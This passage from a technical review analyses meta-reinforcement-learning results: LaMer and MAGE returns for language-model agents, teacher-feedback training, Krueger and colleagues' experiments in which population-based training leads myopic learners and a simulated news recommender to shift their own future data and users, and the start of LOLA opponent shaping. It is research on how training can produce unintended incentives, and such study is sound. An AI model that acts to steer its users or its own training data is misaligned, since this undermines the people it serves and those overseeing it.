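where $N$ is the maximum number of attempts and $\delta$ is a discount between attempts. Jiang and colleagues normally set $\delta$ to 0.6 and gave a reward of 10 for success and nothing for failure. Leaving aside the discount inside each attempt, success is therefore worth 10 on the first attempt, 6 on the second and 3.6 on the third. Early reward counts in full, unlike in E-RL², so a failed first attempt has a real price. It costs 4 if the second attempt succeeds, which is $1-\delta$ of the reward. If $\delta$ is close to 1, a bad start costs almost nothing provided that the agent succeeds soon after.

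The reflection earns nothing when the model writes it. Its training signal comes from reward in the attempts that follow, so it is a pure investment. But, as with RL²'s memory, it is an investment in what the model will have in front of it on its next attempt, and not in a change to its parameters. (Self-edits differ in exactly this respect, since they are text for a parameter update.)

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. In MineSweeper, the model had to clear a six-by-six board with three hidden mines. In Webshop, it had to find and buy a product matching a description in a simulated online shop. In Sokoban, it had to push two boxes onto targets in a small room. Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with three prompting methods and four reinforcement-learning algorithms. The strongest baseline was GiGPO, which scores an attempt by comparing it with a group of others.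 Because LaMer also used GiGPO to optimise its own return, ordinary GiGPO training is the most informative comparison. For each puzzle, ordinary training sampled 24 independent attempts and LaMer sampled eight trials of up to three attempts each, so both methods had the same maximum number of attempts per update. LaMer took about twice as long to train because the attempts in a trial have to run one after another.

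The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved within one, two and three attempts, including a repeat of two tasks with another model, Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task and model | GiGPO: 1 / 2 / 3 attempts | LaMer: 1 / 2 / 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper, Qwen3-4B | 52.0 / 54.9 / 55.1 | 44.1 / 66.4 / 74.4 |
| Webshop, Qwen3-4B | 73.4 / 74.6 / 75.2 | 67.8 / 84.4 / 89.1 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 41.6 / 43.6 / 44.1 | 42.4 / 52.0 / 55.9 |
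| MineSweeper, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 / 41.4 / 42.2 | 47.7 / 61.3 / 65.6 |
| Sokoban, Llama-3.1-8B | 5.9 / 6.3 / 6.3 | 17.6 / 19.9 / 20.3 |

The first two rows are consistent with giving up early reward for more later. LaMer started 7.9 points behind GiGPO on MineSweeper and 5.6 points behind on Webshop, but was well ahead by the second attempt. The later gains also outweighed the weaker start under the training objective. Jiang and colleagues don't make this calculation, but if a success on the second attempt counts as 0.6 of a first-attempt success, and one on the third as 0.36, LaMer scores 60.4 to GiGPO's 53.8 on MineSweeper and 79.5 to 74.3 on Webshop.

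The Sokoban results also fit this account. The whole board is visible from the start, so a failed attempt reveals no hidden information, and LaMer's first attempts were about as good as GiGPO's. But the Llama results don't fit. Llama has the same information hidden from it in MineSweeper as Qwen does, yet LaMer did better than GiGPO with Llama from the first attempt. LaMer may have given up some reward on the first attempt but made up for it through better training overall, or it may not have given up any. This kind of training can therefore lower the first score, but doesn't reliably do so.

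### Did the agents explore, or just vary their guesses?

GiGPO hardly gained from extra attempts, possibly because it kept making the same moves. Jiang and colleagues sampled several attempts at each puzzle, grouped the identical ones, and measured how widely the attempts were spread over the groups. The original model's attempts varied most. Ordinary training made them much more uniform, while LaMer kept more of the variety.

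An agent can do poorly on its first attempt and well by its third just by varying its guesses. Suppose an agent had a 44.1% chance of clearing any MineSweeper board and no memory of earlier attempts. It would clear about 69% of boards within two attempts and 83% within three. LaMer reached 66.4% and 74.4%. The calculation overestimates the later figures because boards differ in difficulty, and those left after a failure tend to be the hard ones. Even so, we can't tell from the scores by attempt whether the agent was searching on purpose or just guessing differently each time.

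The memory experiments give some reason to think that LaMer's agents used what they had found, because the content of their memory affected their later success. They solved 80.5% of MineSweeper boards within three attempts when they could read only their reflections, compared with 69.5% when they had only the record of past moves. With both, they solved 74.4%, perhaps because the reflections alone were more focused. GiGPO agents gained less from memory. Access to past attempts and reflections raised their MineSweeper score from 55.1% to 60.4% but slightly lowered their Webshop score. Jiang and colleagues did not test LaMer's agents with a blank memory. Wiping their memory between attempts would show how much of their improvement came from learning, much as Wang and colleagues removed the reward from their network's inputs.

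The agents may have learned from their first attempts without giving up any reward, since an agent can try its best, fail, and learn from the failure. To attribute the weak start to the cross-episode return, we would want to see first-attempt scores fall as $\delta$ rises, with everything else held fixed.

Jiang and colleagues trained agents with different values of $\delta$ and compared them mainly on success within three attempts. A value of 0.6 worked best on Sokoban and Webshop, and 0.9 on MineSweeper. It makes sense that the game with the most to discover would benefit from more weight on later attempts. But a larger $\delta$ did not always improve the final score, even though it makes the final attempt count for more. As with the fifty-arm bandits in the RL² experiments, training does not always find the strategy that the outer objective rewards.

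LaMer also beat ordinary training on puzzles harder than those it trained on. At the hardest settings, it led by 10 points on Sokoban rooms with more boxes and by 5 points on MineSweeper boards with more mines. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on four kinds of task and held back two others. LaMer scored 81.0% on one held-back kind and 50.2% on the other, against 58.1% and 36.0% for ordinary training. This suggests that LaMer's agents learned something more general than a list of good opening moves, though the results don't show whether they learned to give up early reward.

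LaMer trains agents with a return chosen to reward early exploration. Where the first attempt got worse and the later ones improved, this was the intended result. LaMer is therefore evidence of what such a return can produce, but much weaker evidence that agents would make the same trade under training not designed to encourage it.

### MAGE: reward for doing better than last time

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, kept LaMer's sequence of attempts and reflections but changed the reward. If $R_n$ is the total reward of episode $n$, MAGE gives the agent, at the end of that episode,

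$$D_n=R_n-R_{n-1},\qquad R_0=0$$

so the agent earns reward for improving on its previous episode. Success counts as 10, failure as −10 and an unclear outcome as 0, with small penalties for invalid moves and excessive length. Over three episodes the improvements add up to

$$D_1+D_2+D_3=R_3$$

because everything except the last score cancels. Yang and colleagues accordingly describe MAGE as optimising the final episode, and write that the policy is "not incentivized to maximize rewards in the initial two episodes".

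That description is exact only without a discount between episodes, and MAGE uses the same $\delta=0.6$ as LaMer. Yang and colleagues don't work out what this does to an action in the first episode, but it follows from their definitions. Suppose that all three episodes take place, and ignore the discount inside each one. If the return adds up later improvements in the way LaMer adds up later rewards, the action's score is

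$$D_1+\delta D_2+\delta^2D_3=(1-\delta)R_1+\delta(1-\delta)R_2+\delta^2R_3$$

The first episode's result has a weight of $1-\delta$, because the agent receives $R_1$ in full and then loses $\delta R_1$ when the next episode is compared with it. At $\delta=0.6$ the three weights are 0.4, 0.24 and 0.36, so the first episode counts for slightly more than the last. At $\delta=0.9$ they are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.81, and a poor start lowers the weighted total very little. When $\delta$ is near 1, the loss is close to zero, even if the poor start brings no later benefit. This makes MAGE more permissive than LaMer, where a failed start has a small penalty only if a later attempt succeeds.

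The formula printed in the paper is slightly different. Its later terms are the full returns of later episodes, which already include the episodes after them, so the third episode's improvement enters the first episode's score twice:

$$D_1+\delta D_2+2\delta^2D_3=(1-\delta)R_1+(\delta-2\delta^2)R_2+2\delta^2R_3$$

The weight on $R_1$ is still $1-\delta$, but at $\delta=0.6$ the weights on $R_2$ and $R_3$ become −0.12 and 0.72. Read literally, this formula would give a first-episode action credit for making the second episode worse if the third stayed the same. Yang and colleagues describe the return as inspired by LaMer, so this may be a notation error. If the training code uses the same weights, it creates a small incentive that seems unintended.

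Neither version rewards the agent for failing the first episode to leave more room for improvement. As long as $\delta$ is below 1, $R_1$ has a positive weight, so deliberate failure makes sense only if it brings enough benefit later.

Yang and colleagues also used Qwen3-4B. In Sokoban, MAGE's success rate rose from 40.6% on the first episode to 77.3% by the end, a "slow-start, high-finish" pattern that they take as a sign of strategic probing. In Webshop, it rose from 66.4% to 100% by the fifth episode. However, they define success as having solved the task at least once so far, so the rate can't fall, and an agent that simply kept retrying would also improve. A more informative comparison is with other agents given the same number of attempts, such as GiGPO, which finished at 71.9% on Sokoban and 79.7% on Webshop.

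In Yang and colleagues' own run, LaMer did worse than GiGPO on both tasks, scoring 68.8% on Sokoban and 70.3% on Webshop. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, LaMer had beaten GiGPO by 12 and 14 points on the same tasks. The set-ups differed (Yang and colleagues used the model's built-in thinking mode, which Jiang and colleagues had switched off during the attempts), but a reversal this large suggests that the benefit of LaMer's cross-episode return depends a good deal on the details of the set-up.

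A comparison of reward designs supports the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues kept the series of episodes but replaced MAGE's reward with each episode's score, and trained agents with and without giving actions credit for the scores of later episodes. With that credit, the agent reached 89.8% on ALFWorld, close to MAGE's 91.4%, but barely improved over the episodes on Webshop. Without it, the agent still improved from one episode to the next, though its final scores were lower than MAGE's. Agents can therefore learn from earlier attempts even when training gives the earlier actions no credit for later scores, so improvement across attempts doesn't by itself show that an agent gave up reward to learn more.

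MAGE also trained agents to play tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, a very small version of poker, against a pool of opponents with different strategies. The agent had to infer from earlier games which kind of opponent it was facing. By its last game of tic-tac-toe against a search program, MAGE had a success rate of 67.2%, compared with 60.2% for LaMer and 41.4% for GiGPO. In poker, MAGE and GiGPO both reached the theoretical maximum of 65.6%. Each opponent's strategy was fixed, so the agent could learn about its opponent from early games but couldn't change how the opponent would later play.

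### Learning from a teacher without a weaker first answer

Two studies from Google DeepMind in 2026 found better learning across attempts, with no sign that the models gave up reward early to learn more for later. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026), a student model tries to solve a maths problem, and a teacher model that has the solution comments on wrong answers without giving the solution away. The student earns a reward of 1 if it gets the answer right before running out of turns. The method is called RL²F, partly as a reference to RL², because here too the model adapts during the trial without changing its parameters.

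Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model, did equally well on the first answer whether it was trained with RL²F or with ordinary single-answer training, but the RL²F version's lead grew with each further turn. The skill also carried over from maths to other subjects. After RL²F training only on maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 38.9% on three other kinds of problem with a teacher's help, while ordinary training left it at 31.9%, the same as before training.

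Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, used nearly the same setup but explicitly penalized delay, discounting the reward by 0.7 per turn. They trained on conversations of up to four turns and tested on up to ten. The first answers were again about as good as those from single-answer training, even when single-answer training used groups of samples four times as large, and the later answers were better.

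The teacher is probably why the student didn't have to give up any reward. The teacher corrects wrong answers, so the student can learn about as much from giving its best answer as from trying a worse one. On the slot machine, by contrast, the most rewarding first pull brings no information.

In these studies, the closest agents come to giving up reward now is asking a question. A question takes a turn that could have gone to an answer, and under Cook and colleagues' discount, a correct answer is worth 30% less if it comes one turn later. Questions became more common only slowly during their training, so they added a preliminary stage, "Q-priming", in which the model imitated conversations where useful questions had replaced some of its wrong answers. The model still asked questions after the reinforcement learning that followed, and its final performance was better than when the preliminary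 stage had no inserted questions.

They then tested the primed model on problems that a simulated user revealed piece by piece. It made far fewer premature attempts to answer than the original model and was more than five times as likely to ask a clarifying question. The outer loop could thus sustain the habit of spending a turn on gathering information, but examples were needed for the model to learn it quickly.

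## Can an outer loop make a short-sighted learner change its own future data?

LaMer and MAGE used returns that counted later reward because their designers wanted the agents to act in ways that would improve later attempts. In 2020, Krueger and colleagues studied a case where the designers don't want this. The inner learner is myopic, and an engineer adds an outer loop for an ordinary purpose such as tuning the learning rate. In their experiments, adding the outer loop sometimes made the learner accept a worse result now in exchange for easier data later. A 2019 workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, had already made the argument with a single test environment. The 2020 paper has two such environments, called unit tests, and a simulated news recommender.

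### How population-based training works

Most of these experiments use population-based training as the outer loop. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for tuning hyperparameters, the settings of a learning process. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Engineers usually fix hyperparameters in advance and need many runs to find good ones. Population-based training instead adjusts them during a single run of many learners.

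Each learner has its own parameters and its own hyperparameters. All of them train in the ordinary way for an interval of $T$ steps, and then the outer loop does three things:

1. It measures how well each learner is doing.
2. It overwrites the worst 20% of learners with copies of learners from the best 20%, parameters and hyperparameters included.
3. It changes the hyperparameters slightly at random, typically by multiplying each one by 0.8 or 1.2.

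Training then continues for another interval. (Jaderberg and colleagues change the settings only of learners that have just received a copy, while Krueger and colleagues describe changing every learner's.) The theoretical paper *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes the process as continuous gradient learning with less frequent jumps, each of which moves a learner to the parameters of a fitter one.

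Krueger and colleagues chose population-based training because its outer loop has unusual control over the learners. Most tuning methods influence a learner's parameters only through its settings, but population-based training also selects among the parameters themselves, many times in one run. If a learner happens to behave in a way that improves its later scores, copying can spread that behaviour even if no setting of the learning rate would have produced it. Jaderberg and colleagues noticed a harmless version of this, in which agents that got lucky while exploring their environment soon took over more of the population, and all the learners benefited.

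In the unit tests, the outer loop scored each learner by its reward, or its negative loss, on the last step of the interval. The inner loop optimised the same quantity, and no part of the set-up had an explicit long-term objective.

### A guess that makes the next one easier

In the first unit test, the learner has no inputs. At every step it makes two guesses, $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$, and then receives two random numbers to compare them with:

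$$y_1\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\,s\sigma^2),\qquad y_2\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

$\mathcal{N}(m,v)$ is a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $v$, and $s$ is a hidden state that is either 0 or 1. Both numbers average zero in either state, so the best pair of guesses at any given moment is $(0,0)$. But the next state depends on the present guess. If $\hat y_2$ is above 0.5, the next $s$ is 0, and $y_1$ will then be exactly zero instead of random. Otherwise the next $s$ is 1. (The paper's introduction swaps the two targets. This is the version in its formal definition.)

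The loss is the squared error. Suppose a learner always guesses 0 for the first number and some constant $c$ for the second. Adding up the errors on both, its long-run average loss is

$$1+c^2+\sigma^2\ \text{ if } c\le 0.5,\qquad 1+c^2\ \text{ if } c>0.5$$

The 1 is the unavoidable error from the randomness of $y_2$. Honest guessing, with $c=0$, gives an error of $1+\sigma^2$, while a guess just above 0.5 gives about 1.25. The learner accepts about 0.25 of extra error at each step to remove an error of $\sigma^2$ at the next one, which lowers the total whenever $\sigma^2$ is above 0.25.

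Gradient descent on the present loss does not favour this trade. The average slope of that loss with respect to $\hat y_2$ is $2\hat y_2$, so the updates move the guess towards zero on average. The slope calculation also treats the state as given.

The outer loop can't calculate the trade either, but it can copy a learner that has made it by chance. This can happen because each inner step moves the guess towards the latest number, which adds random error. If the guess moves a fraction $a$ of the way each time, its values scatter around zero with variance $a/(2-a)$. At $a=0.02$ the standard deviation is 0.1, so the threshold of 0.5 is five standard deviations away and the learner will almost never cross it. At $a=0.4$ the standard deviation is 0.5, and the guess is above the threshold about 16% of the time. Since the outer loop also tunes the learning rate, selection might favour settings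 that make crossings more frequent as well as learners that have already crossed. Krueger and colleagues don't separate the two effects.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own last move

The second unit test is a game. In the classic prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here the agent's opponent is its own previous move, and the rewards are:

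| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating costs 1/2 at once, in either row, and adds 1 to the next reward. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent cooperates, and let $c$ be 1 if its last move was to cooperate and 0 if it was to defect. The expected reward on the present step is

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=c-\tfrac12p-\tfrac12$$

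With $c$ fixed, raising $p$ lowers this at a rate of 1/2. But over many steps the agent's own policy also determines $c$, whose average is $p$. The long-run average reward is therefore

$$p-\tfrac12p-\tfrac12=\frac{p-1}{2}$$

which rises with $p$ at a rate of 1/2, from −1/2 for an agent that always defects to 0 for one that always cooperates. A learner that counted the next reward with weight $w$ would have a slope of $w-\tfrac12$, so it would cooperate if $w$ were above 1/2. The slot machine's threshold for testing an unknown arm was half that.

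A myopic learner should defect, so Krueger and colleagues count defection as passing the test. An agent fails if it cooperates more often than it defects. Cooperation is the bad outcome here because it stands for any way an agent might invest in its future data when the designers didn't want it to.

The inner loop is REINFORCE with $\gamma=0$. The learner is the agent mentioned earlier whose policy is a single number, here passed through a logistic function. It can't observe its previous move. Krueger and colleagues also varied how much immediate reward the agent gives up by cooperating, including versions where it gives up nothing or gains reward, to help distinguish a real bias towards cooperation from chance or poor optimisation.

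The learners passed both tests almost every time without an outer loop, but often failed with population-based training. In the prediction test, their guesses for the second number rose, and in the game, many of them learned to cooperate. The reward and the loss stayed the same, and only the way the learners were selected changed.

As Krueger and colleagues had predicted, failures were more common with shorter intervals and larger populations. Shorter intervals led to more failures because they gave the outer loop more chances to act on the population. Larger populations did so because they were more likely to contain a few unusual learners that selection could spread. In the game, the researchers tested populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. Each agent's one parameter starts at a random value from a standard normal distribution, so about 1.4% of agents begin with a cooperation probability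 above 0.9. A population of 1,000 will have around 14 such agents, while a population of 10 has a 13% chance of having at least one.

### Why the outer loop favours cooperators on a single step's reward

The outer loop uses only the last reward in the interval, and on any single step defecting gives 1/2 more reward than cooperating, so it seems that selection should favour defectors, as the inner loop does.

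It doesn't, because the last reward also depends on the move before it. An agent that cooperates often will usually have cooperated on the previous step, so it will usually be in the better row of the table when the outer loop scores it. If each agent's previous move came from the policy it still has, its expected score is again $(p-1)/2$. Defecting is better within any one row, but frequent cooperators score higher on average because they are more often in the better row.

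In a large population whose values of $p$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one agent in six will have cooperated and then defected, which earns the top reward of 1/2. These agents have an average $p$ of 0.5. The rest of the top fifth will have cooperated twice, for a reward of 0, and agents that do this have an average $p$ of 0.75. The top fifth therefore averages about 0.54 and, by the same reasoning, the bottom fifth averages about 0.46. One round of copying replaces the bottom fifth with copies of the top fifth, which raises the population's average $p$ by about 1/60.

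Meanwhile, each inner step with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the average by about $\eta/60$, if $\eta$ is small. Over one interval, the net change is

$$\Delta\bar p\approx\frac{1-\eta T}{60}$$

so the outer loop wins when the interval is shorter than $1/\eta$, which is 10 steps for a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps for 0.01. The paper doesn't make this calculation, and it describes only the start of training. As copying makes the learners more alike, there is less variation to select from. Copying might also spread low learning rates, because a cooperator that learns slowly stays a cooperator for longer. Still, it shows why the length of the interval matters so much when the two loops push in opposite directions.

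Krueger and colleagues give a smaller example in their appendix, with five agents, no inner loop and selection after every step. Since 20% of five is one, each selection copies the best agent over the worst. All five agents cooperate until one, $A_1$, switches to defecting.

| Step | $A_1$ | $A_2$ | $A_3$ to $A_5$ | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects: 1/2 | cooperates: 0 | cooperate: 0 | $A_1$ over $A_2$ |
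| 2 | defects: −1/2 | defects: 1/2 | cooperate: 0 | $A_2$ over $A_1$ (no change) |
| 3 | defects: −1/2 | defects: −1/2 | cooperate: 0 | a cooperator over $A_1$ |
| 4 | cooperates: −1 | defects: −1/2 | cooperate: 0 | a cooperator over $A_1$ (no change) |
| 5 | cooperates: 0 | defects: −1/2 | cooperate: 0 | a cooperator over $A_2$ |

The appendix follows the example through step 2 and then says that the cycle repeats. But under the paper's reward table, the defectors do worse than a repeating cycle would imply. Each defector gets the high reward once, for defecting right after cooperation, and then scores below the cooperators until copying removes it. After step 5, every agent cooperates again.

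If instead all five agents defect and one switches to cooperating, it scores −1 on its first step and the outer loop immediately replaces it with a defector. With an interval of two steps, the same agent would cooperate twice before the outer loop scored it. Its second reward would be 0, better than everyone else's −1/2, so the outer loop would copy it to other agents. In this simplified version, selection after every step can therefore preserve cooperation that is already common, but a single cooperator needs a longer interval to spread.

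### Separating the two mechanisms

Krueger and colleagues suggest that population-based training reveals the incentive in at least two ways. The outer loop may optimise over a longer period than the inner loop, and it may exploit the correlation between an agent's current policy and the state that its past actions produced. The first explanation is not enough because agents cooperated even with $T=1$, when the outer loop optimises over no longer a period than the inner loop. To check each explanation, they ran a control algorithm that has only one of the two properties.

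For the longer horizon, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that also uses REINFORCE. It adjusts the agent's parameter to raise the sum of the last $T$ rewards. Each of the $T$ moves loses 1/2 when the agent cooperates, and every move except the last adds 1 to a reward inside the same interval. The sum therefore changes with $p$ at the rate

$$-\frac{T}{2}+(T-1)=\frac{T}{2}-1$$

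This is −1/2 at $T=1$, zero at $T=2$ and positive for larger $T$. At $T=1$ the outer loop adds to the inner loop's push towards defecting. Krueger and colleagues found cooperation only with intervals above 1, as this mechanism would predict.

Cooperation was also higher with an interval of 100 than with 10, the opposite of the trend in population-based training. The formula explains at least part of this. The slope per step is 0.4 for an interval of 10 and 0.49 for an interval of 100, because a smaller share of the benefits falls outside the longer interval. In population-based training, the score covers only one step however long the interval is, so a longer interval mostly gives the inner loop more time to undo the effects of selection.

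The correlation does not help here because REINFORCE assigns credit by comparing what follows from cooperating with what follows from defecting, and with $T=1$ the state was set before the agent chose. Population-based training instead compares whole agents, each together with the state its earlier moves left behind.

To test the correlation on its own, they used Q-learning with no outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action, written $Q$, and mostly takes the action with the higher estimate. With $\gamma=0$ and no observations, the estimate is the average reward the agent has received after that action. The agent also acted at random 10% of the time to keep trying both actions.

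If the agent were equally likely to be in either state, its estimates would be the averages of the two columns in the reward table, 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and it would defect. But an agent that has been cooperating for a while is mostly in the good state, so many of its cooperative moves earn 0, while an agent that has been defecting mostly earns −1/2. The average rewards it has seen can therefore make cooperation look about as good as defection, although cooperation is worse in both states.

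An occasional defection after cooperation still earns 1/2, which raises $Q$ for defecting. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent defects repeatedly, earning −1/2 each time after the first, and the estimate falls until the agent goes back to cooperating. In the runs where cooperation lasted, the two estimates stayed close together at around −0.07. Setting the long-run reward $(p-1)/2$ equal to −0.07 gives a cooperation rate $p$ of 86%, which fits the 80% to 90% observed in these runs.

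The paper's main text reports this outcome in three of five runs. The appendix adds more runs, for a total of 30, and the outcome occurred in only 10 of them. To get it, Krueger and colleagues set the first state to "cooperate" and gave the agent one artificial memory of defecting twice and earning −1/2. Without this kind of start, every agent learned to defect. The cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, though they note that they haven't proved it would last forever.

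The Q-learning result is fragile, but it shows that setting $\gamma$ to zero does not guarantee myopic behaviour. It also shows that behaviour can look far-sighted because of a statistical mistake. The agent's averages mix up the reward that cooperating causes with the reward that tends to accompany it. In this game the mistake happens to raise the long-run reward, but in another environment it could lower it.

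### A news recommender with changeable readers

The third experiment is a crude model of a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, and more loyal types arrive more often. The recommender, a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units, uses only the reader's type to choose which type of article to put in the top position. The reader then clicks on an article according to their own interests, and the network learns to predict these clicks.

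What the site shows also changes its readers. Let $g_x$ be the loyalty of reader type $x$, $W_{x,y}$ its interest in article type $y$, and $\hat y$ the article in the top position. After each visit,

$$g_x\leftarrow g_x+0.03\,W_{x,\hat y},\qquad W_{x,\hat y}\leftarrow W_{x,\hat y}+0.003$$

and the simulation then rescales the interests of that reader type to a fixed total size. Loyalty thus grows when readers see something they like and shrinks when they see something they dislike. Interest in an article grows whenever the site puts it on top. The first rule changes who visits the site, and the second changes what a given visitor will click on.

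Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders side by side, each with its own copy of the same initial readers. They compared ordinary training with population-based training over 20 runs, using matching random seeds. Every 10 steps, the outer loop selected for accuracy by copying learners. It never changed a hyperparameter, so any difference had to come from selection among parameters.

Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner and more accurate overall. It also made the mix of readers and their interests change faster, and the interests ended up further from where they started. The mix typically collapsed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. The runs were long enough to include this collapse, so the extra change was not just a temporary effect of faster learning.

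But a more accurate recommender might change its readers more however it was trained, because it shows them more of what they like, which in the simulation makes them more loyal and strengthens their existing interests. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared the two kinds of training at equal accuracy. Readers changed less under population-based training than under ordinary training when accuracy was below about 60%, and more when it was above that. The researchers interpret this to mean that only fairly strong learners could respond to the incentive that the outer loop had revealed.

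This comparison is better than the raw one, but it isn't decisive. Accuracy depends partly on how the readers have changed, because readers are easier to predict when only one type is left. Two recommenders with the same accuracy may have reached it in different ways and after different lengths of time. It would help to test the trained networks on identical groups of new readers, with learning switched off, and measure how much each network changes them.

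The 60% figure is hard to interpret. In the equations as printed, each type's ten interests form a vector of length 1, which a softmax function turns into click probabilities. No article's click probability can then exceed about 24%, so no recommender could be right more often than that. The code presumably scaled the interests differently or measured accuracy another way, so the threshold shouldn't be applied to other settings.

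The results also depended on the rates of change. They held up as long as the initial mix of readers was roughly even and the mix changed faster than the interests did. Krueger and colleagues conjecture that if interests change too abruptly, the task itself changes too much for the outer loop to take advantage of the shift. (Context swapping, the remedy they propose, worked in the unit tests but not here.)

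The recommender is more realistic than the unit tests but gives weaker evidence that an incentive caused the behaviour. In the game, cooperation lowers the immediate reward, so the inner loop trains against it and something else must explain why it appears. But in the recommender, good predictions can change readers in the same way even without an incentive to change them.

### From the unit tests to real training

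Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the possibility of influencing future data into all three environments. Their experiments test whether a learning process will exploit that possibility, and don't measure how often it arises in real training. In both unit tests, the influence is also simple and the benefit arrives one step later.

In practice, population-based training has mostly used much longer intervals between rounds of copying. For agents playing games, Jaderberg and colleagues used intervals of 1 to 10 million steps of experience, with populations of 10 to 80. The interval was 2,000 training steps for machine translation and 5,000 for image generation. They wanted each interval to be long enough for significant gradient learning. If an inner loop trains away a behaviour as steadily as it trains away cooperation in the game, intervals of this length give it plenty of time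 to remove that behaviour.

A long interval between selection steps gives less protection against behavior that doesn't reduce immediate reward. If cooperating were like this, the inner loop would not systematically train against it, and even occasional selection could gradually make it common. Many ways of influencing future data may also leave immediate reward intact. For instance, a recommender might have two equally accurate ways of ranking the news, one of which makes its readers more predictable a month later.

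Short intervals also have a limitation. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) identifies greedy selection as a key weakness of population-based training, because the outer loop picks winners by their intermediate results. Frequent selection did produce the more far-sighted behaviour in the unit tests, but there the benefit came quickly enough to be included in the score. If a behaviour lowered reward at first and took 1,000 steps to bring a benefit, a learner that adopted it would score below average through many rounds of copying, and the outer loop would probably overwrite the learner before the benefit arrived.

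Copying parameters also matters. An outer loop that only chose a learning rate could favour settings that make the behaviour more likely, but it couldn't preserve a particular learner that had developed it. A developer who picks the best of several saved checkpoints also selects parameters, though far less often than in these experiments. The outer REINFORCE loop shows that copying isn't strictly necessary, but that loop also acted directly on the parameters.

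Population-based training has been rare for language models, but this may be changing. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, trained populations of eight models with 4 or 9 billion parameters on puzzles, maths, coding and simulated office tasks. A program checked each answer and supplied the reward. Their outer loop is more cautious than the original method's. Only learners in the bottom quarter can be changed, and the loop overwrites one only if it is well behind the best learner.

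Their results show that copying can strongly affect what a population learns. Starting from poorly chosen settings, eight independent learners averaged 40.9% on a test set of puzzles towards the end of training. Copying alone raised this to 70.1%, and copying combined with random changes to the settings raised it to 76.4%. With well-chosen settings, the differences were small. Independent learners averaged 75.4%, compared with 77.7% for copying alone and 77.6% for both. The intervals can also be much shorter than in 2017 if we count training iterations. On the puzzles, consecutive evaluations used checkpoints at most 20 iterations apart, although not every evaluation informed the copying decisions. But each of these iterations involves far more work than a step in the unit tests, so the two counts aren't directly comparable.

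The outer loop here is powerful, but the incentive from the unit tests seems to be absent. The scores that decide which model is copied come from a fixed set of validation problems, and a model can't make those problems easier through its answers during training. The recommenders, by contrast, could change the readers who would later test them.

A model could still have a milder influence, by changing the data for its own next update. If one model tries more varied solutions and so learns more from each batch, it should score higher on later validation problems, and the outer loop will tend to copy it. The effect would resemble that of E-MAML, which gives credit for pre-update data, but it would come from selection. Xu and colleagues compare performance and study how the settings evolve, but these results don't show whether selection changed how the models explore.

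As of October 2026, the 2020 experiments appear to have no published replication, and no larger test of the same effect appears to exist, though informal code reproduces parts of the game. The natural next test would put a population of language models in a persistent environment, such as a simulated service whose users remember earlier conversations. An outer loop would copy models according to how well they do with those same users. Testing several copying intervals, and including a control group that meets new users before every evaluation, would distinguish the effect that selection has on the users from ordinary improvement.

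## Can agents learn to steer the training updates of other learners?

In Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, readers changed according to fixed rules that the researchers wrote. When the environment contains a second learning agent, that agent changes according to its training algorithm instead. It computes its next update from the last episode, so the first agent can act in ways that make the second a more useful partner, or a weaker rival, in later episodes. The first agent can learn to exploit these future updates if its own training credits its actions for their effects on later episodes.

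The usual test is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents play many rounds and can react to earlier moves. In most of these experiments, each agent gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. A naive learner treats the other agent as a fixed part of the environment, and two naive learners usually end up always defecting. They would do better with tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

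### LOLA: looking one update ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method called LOLA that builds the opponent's next update into an agent's own learning rule. Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the two agents' parameters, and $V^1$ and $V^2$ their expected returns, each of which depends on both sets of parameters. A naive agent 1 raises $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$. A LOLA agent raises the return it expects after the opponent has learned, which for a small update $\Delta\theta^2$ is

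$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)\approx V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)+(\Delta\theta^2)^{\top}\nabla_2V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

Here $\nabla_1$ and $\nabla_2$ are gradients with respect to $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$. LOLA takes the opponent to be a naive learner with step size $\eta$, so that $\Delta\theta^2=\eta\nabla_2V^2$. This update depends on $\theta^1$ too, because the opponent's best direction depends on how agent 1 plays. Differentiating with respect to $\theta^1$ therefore gives three terms:

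$$\underbrace{\nabla_1V^1}_{\text{naive gradient}}+\underbrace{\eta\,(\nabla_1\nabla_2V^2)\,\nabla_2V^1}_{\text{shaping term}}+\underbrace{\eta\,(\nabla_1\nabla_2V^1)\,\nabla_2V^2}_{\text{dropped term}}$$

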